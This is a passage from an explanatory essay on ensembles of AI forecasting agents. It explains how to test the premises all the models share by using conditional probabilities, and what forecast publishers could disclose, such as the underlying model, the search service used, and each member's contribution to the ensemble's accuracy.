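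A supervisor that looked for disagreements among the ten forecasts and searched for evidence to settle them scored 0.1125. It replaced the mean only when it had high confidence in its revision. The design is promising, but it beat the mean by only 0.0015, which is slightly less than the 0.0017 difference between the report's two figures for a single forecast on these questions (0.1182 and 0.1199). Because the supervisor looks for disagreements, it also has no reason to investigate a false premise that all ten runs accept.

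### Testing a premise before the outcome

To find a premise that every model accepts, the analyst has to ask about it directly. Let E be the event that the central bank cuts its rate, and A the premise that inflation keeps falling. She asks for three probabilities: P(A), the probability of the premise, P(E given A), and P(E given not A). They combine as

P(E) = P(A) × P(E given A) + [1 − P(A)] × P(E given not A)

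Suppose the models put the chance of a cut at 0.9 if inflation keeps falling and 0.2 if it doesn't. If P(A), the probability that inflation keeps falling, is 0.95, the chance of a cut is 0.855 + 0.01 = 0.865. If P(A) is 0.6, it is 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62. The models' original forecasts averaged about 0.9, which fits these numbers only if inflation is certain to keep falling. The analyst has therefore learned, before the bank decides, that the models never allowed for inflation to stop falling.

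The difference between the two conditional probabilities shows how much a premise matters. Here it is 0.7, so lowering P(A) by one percentage point lowers the forecast by 0.7 points. If the models had given 0.9 and 0.85, the analyst could set inflation aside and test another premise. She should ask for the three numbers in separate sessions, since a model that has just given a forecast of 90% may give numbers that reproduce it.

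The test is of little use if she takes P(A) from the same models and they are all overconfident about it. She can instead get it from an outside source, such as a survey of economists or a prediction market on inflation. This is easier than finding an outside forecast for every question, because one estimate of P(A) serves all the questions that depend on it. She can also use it to estimate the risk of betting on several of those questions. Suppose two bets each have a 90% chance of winning if inflation keeps falling and a 20% chance if it doesn't, and are otherwise unrelated. With P(A) at 0.6, each loses 38% of the time. If the bets were independent, both would lose 14% of the time, but because they share the premise, both lose 26% of the time.

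Intelligence analysts use a similar exercise called the key assumptions check. They write down their current judgement, list the premises it depends on, including unstated ones, and ask why they believe each one and what would make it false. Conditional forecasts add numbers to this exercise, so analysts can see which premises matter most, but someone still has to think of the premises. A model's explanation is a good place to start, though it may omit the assumption that most influenced the forecast. The analyst can also ask each model to suppose that its forecast turned out wrong and describe the most likely reason.

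The formula is a basic rule of probability, but whether models forecast better when someone breaks a question up in this way needs testing. Nobody appears to have tried this yet on an ensemble of forecasting agents. The nearest existing work, which Tao and colleagues cite, scores forecasters before the outcome is known by checking whether their predictions on related questions agree. A model could pass such a check perfectly while giving P(A) as 0.95 when the evidence supports 0.6.

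Testing the conditional forecasts would be slow because researchers can score P(E given not A) only when the premise turns out false. If premises hold 95% of the time, they would need about 1,000 questions to score 50 of those forecasts. They could speed this up by choosing premises closer to even odds. Until the conditional forecasts have been scored, the analyst can use the test to find out what her forecast depends on, but she has less reason to trust the recombined number over the original.

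### Reporting and disclosure

People who rely on published forecasts could look for shared premises more easily if the publishers described their ensembles. Spiro proposes that forecasting platforms measure and report the effective diversity of their forecasters, and that regulators consider requiring disclosure of AI use in important forecasts. For disease forecasts, Dudley and Eisenberg suggest publishing the correlations between models' errors, along with how much each model improves the ensemble. They would update the correlations regularly, since these can change.

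An effective number of forecasters calculated from ordinary error correlations would be a poor headline figure. In an earlier example, forecasters with entirely separate misjudgements had an error correlation of 0.84 because they shared the same outcome noise. Ten of them would have an effective number of about 1.2, even though averaging their forecasts divides the variance of their misjudgements by ten. The effective number would fall further as they became more accurate, so a platform's best forecasters would look like copies of one another.

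It is better to report each member's contribution to the ensemble, which a platform can measure by calculating the ensemble's Brier score with and without that member. Outcome noise largely cancels because both versions are scored on the same outcomes. Just adding noise to a member's forecasts also can't improve this figure, as it could a correlation. But the calculation fails with near-duplicates. If two members are identical, removing either one changes little because the other remains, so both seem worthless even if losing both would make the ensemble worse. Platforms should therefore also calculate the score with similar members removed as a group.

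Disclosing the underlying model takes little effort and would reveal the simplest kind of false agreement, when two differently branded agents run on the same model, but not assumptions that different companies' models share. Disclosing the search service may be just as informative. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, switching services changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the models they tested.

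An analyst needs to know which model and search service each agent used, whether it saw a market price or another agent's forecast, and which premise would change its answer most. She doesn't need companies' full methods, which they may resist publishing. Bright Line Watch already publishes its agents' reasoning, so adding a probability for the main premise would be a small change. If three agents all gave a 99% chance that inflation would keep falling, she would know to check that estimate first.
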